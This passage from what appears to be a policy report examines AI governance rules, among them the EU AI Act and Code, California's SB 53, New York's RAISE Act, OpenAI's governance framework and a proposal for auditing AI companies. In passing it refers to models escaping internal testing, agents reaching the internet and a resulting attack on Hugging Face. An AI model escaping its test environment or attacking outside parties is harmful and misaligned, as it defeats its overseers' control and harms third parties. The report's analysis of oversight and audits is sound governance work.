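The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research and the models escaped during internal testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could still apply if the escapes were treated as a failure of risk assessment during research. The Code partly supports this view, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risk throughout a model's life,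 including during development. But a voluntary promise cannot extend the law, so a court might still find that the exemption applies.

Even where the law clearly applies, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, say they want the EU to be able to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Employees can help fill this gap. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel, and the AI Office has since launched one, Mätzler reports. Such a channel would have given the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring another place to report their concerns.

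### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and, as amended, closely resembles California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
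|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal governance | Publish a framework that describes it, and follow the framework | Much the same |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | No equivalent section; general employment law applies |
| Outside audit | Not required; the company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Not required |
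| Reporting a serious incident | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires a company to describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework. A company could write that its head of research decides whether each model is safe enough to release, and it would comply as long as the head of research did decide. If another company promised that an independent committee would approve every release, and then released a model without asking the committee, it would break the law, even though the structure it described was better.

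Having to describe their internal structures makes companies more honest about them, but not necessarily more careful. The main benefit is that outsiders can compare the descriptions and criticise the weak ones.

SB 53 does require one specific structure, an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious risks can report a danger. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This would get a warning past a dismissive manager, but perhaps not quickly. If an OpenAI employee had used such a channel in late May 2026 to report that agents were reaching the internet, the directors might not have heard until after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

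### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It is the framework that SB 53 requires, but only a public summary of the document that OpenAI gives to the EU's AI Office, which may contain more about who does what.

The public version contains few names. OpenAI makes one company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for the Code. OpenAI Ireland's board is responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU.

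| Role in the EU Code | What OpenAI's public framework discloses |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes |
| Ownership | No individual executive |
| Support and monitoring | No individual executive; ongoing legal and compliance reviews |
| Assurance | No head of internal audit or equivalent |

OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. The appendix explains who decides on a release, but readers still can't find out which executive is answerable for a particular risk, such as a cyberattack. The Irish board's directors could presumably object to releasing a model in Europe, but OpenAI does not explain how they would learn about a dangerous training run in the United States or what they could do about it.

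OpenAI is more specific about how it changes the document. The Safety Advisory Group can propose an update, and so can executive leadership, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the chief information security officer and the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the company needs. OpenAI presents important changes to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is less than asking for their approval. It then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

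Giving lawyers control of the process makes sense for a legal document, but they may be slow to notice a technical reason for a change. The two department heads would be more likely to notice one, but the July reorganisation left it unclear who, if anyone, holds the Preparedness post.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It lists four commitments that OpenAI left out or weakened:

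- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. The new framework does not.
- OpenAI commits itself in the older document to working with outside evaluators, but says in the new one only that it "may" seek their input.
- The Safety Advisory Group no longer has clear responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.
- The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, while the older one also covers internal use.

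These differences matter because a company that breaks its published framework can face penalties under SB 53. OpenAI has said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so its staff may not behave any differently. But if OpenAI kept developing a Critical model, California could not use the new framework to penalize it.

The new framework is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using models to interfere in elections. OpenAI explicitly says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It has therefore accepted legal duties for a wider range of harms, but it has promised less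 about how it will prevent the worst ones.

OpenAI must have a particular structure under a 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to restructure in return for 20 concessions. When the new corporation's directors decide on safety or security issues, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee can require stronger protections or halt a release. The corporation must also give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

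Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that OpenAI's non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. OpenAI had also not yet appointed a second director to join Zico Kolter in sitting only on the non-profit's board, though it had until late October to do so. This shows that structural duties also have a weakness, since a committee can have all the right powers but lack the people to use them.

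### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. SB 53 mostly doesn't require such structures, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

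The accord is also loose enough that a company could do little and still keep each promise. A committee might meet twice a year, and an auditor might check that the company has filled in its forms without testing whether the safeguards work. OpenAI already had a board committee, so that part of the accord requires little change there. The outside auditor could make more difference, and a company could show it was serious by publishing the auditor's name, what the auditor may see and who receives the report.

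Embedded evaluators may learn more than visiting auditors. They work inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's, but are employed by another organisation. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI has since begun to do this through its November agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic relied on internal data that the company supplied. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could look for records the company hadn't thought to provide.

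An outside evaluator might have helped at OpenAI on 27 June by asking why on-call staff advised that the hacking test need not stop. But an evaluator has no power to stop a test, and the company can decline to renew the evaluator's arrangement. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may also come to share their assumptions, as risk staff at some banks did.

### A plan for auditing AI companies

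*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more formal system, in which auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

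Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions, because a test of a finished model can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, they could have checked the environment of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face and asked how staff reported problems with it, which an auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to do.

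That requires access to the inner workings of models, the training process, and records of decisions and of how the company allocates computing power. Auditors would also interview staff. An auditor with the allocation records, for example, could have established whether OpenAI gave Superalignment the computing power it had promised.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit could miss something a company was determined to hide.

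Audits can also go out of date within days. If an auditor confirms on Monday that a test environment has no internet access, an engineer could invalidate that finding by changing the network on Wednesday. Under the proposal, the auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when one of them changed. Automated monitoring would track conditions that change quickly, while people would review slower-changing ones, such as safety culture, periodically and after major incidents.

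### Secrecy, skill and who pays

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A description of how a model's safeguards work could help an attacker, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would have to trust the summary.

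The board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would often see a shortened version. This is better than showing the findings only to management, because directors would know what the published version left out. Readers outside the company still couldn't check all the evidence, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

Finding enough skilled auditors will be difficult. The proposal includes an accreditation scheme and would let firms with different expertise work together, so that one could test a model while another examined the company's security. It also includes a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, to prevent conflicts of interest. The waiting period would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model work at those companies. A researcher who had to spend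 a year away from the field might prefer to join a competing lab, and much of what she knew would be out of date by the time she could start as an auditor.

Payment is the hardest problem, because auditors whom a company chooses and pays have the same reason to be lenient as the factories' auditors in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also want an independent body to check the auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. They do not settle on a different way of paying auditors, saying only that the alternatives need urgent study.

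The EU Code has a stricter test for outside evaluators, who count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An audit firm that earned 40% of its income from one lab would struggle to meet that test. A common fund like the one in Gujarat would remove most of that dependence, but the labs would still control access to their models unless a regulator could order them to give auditors access.
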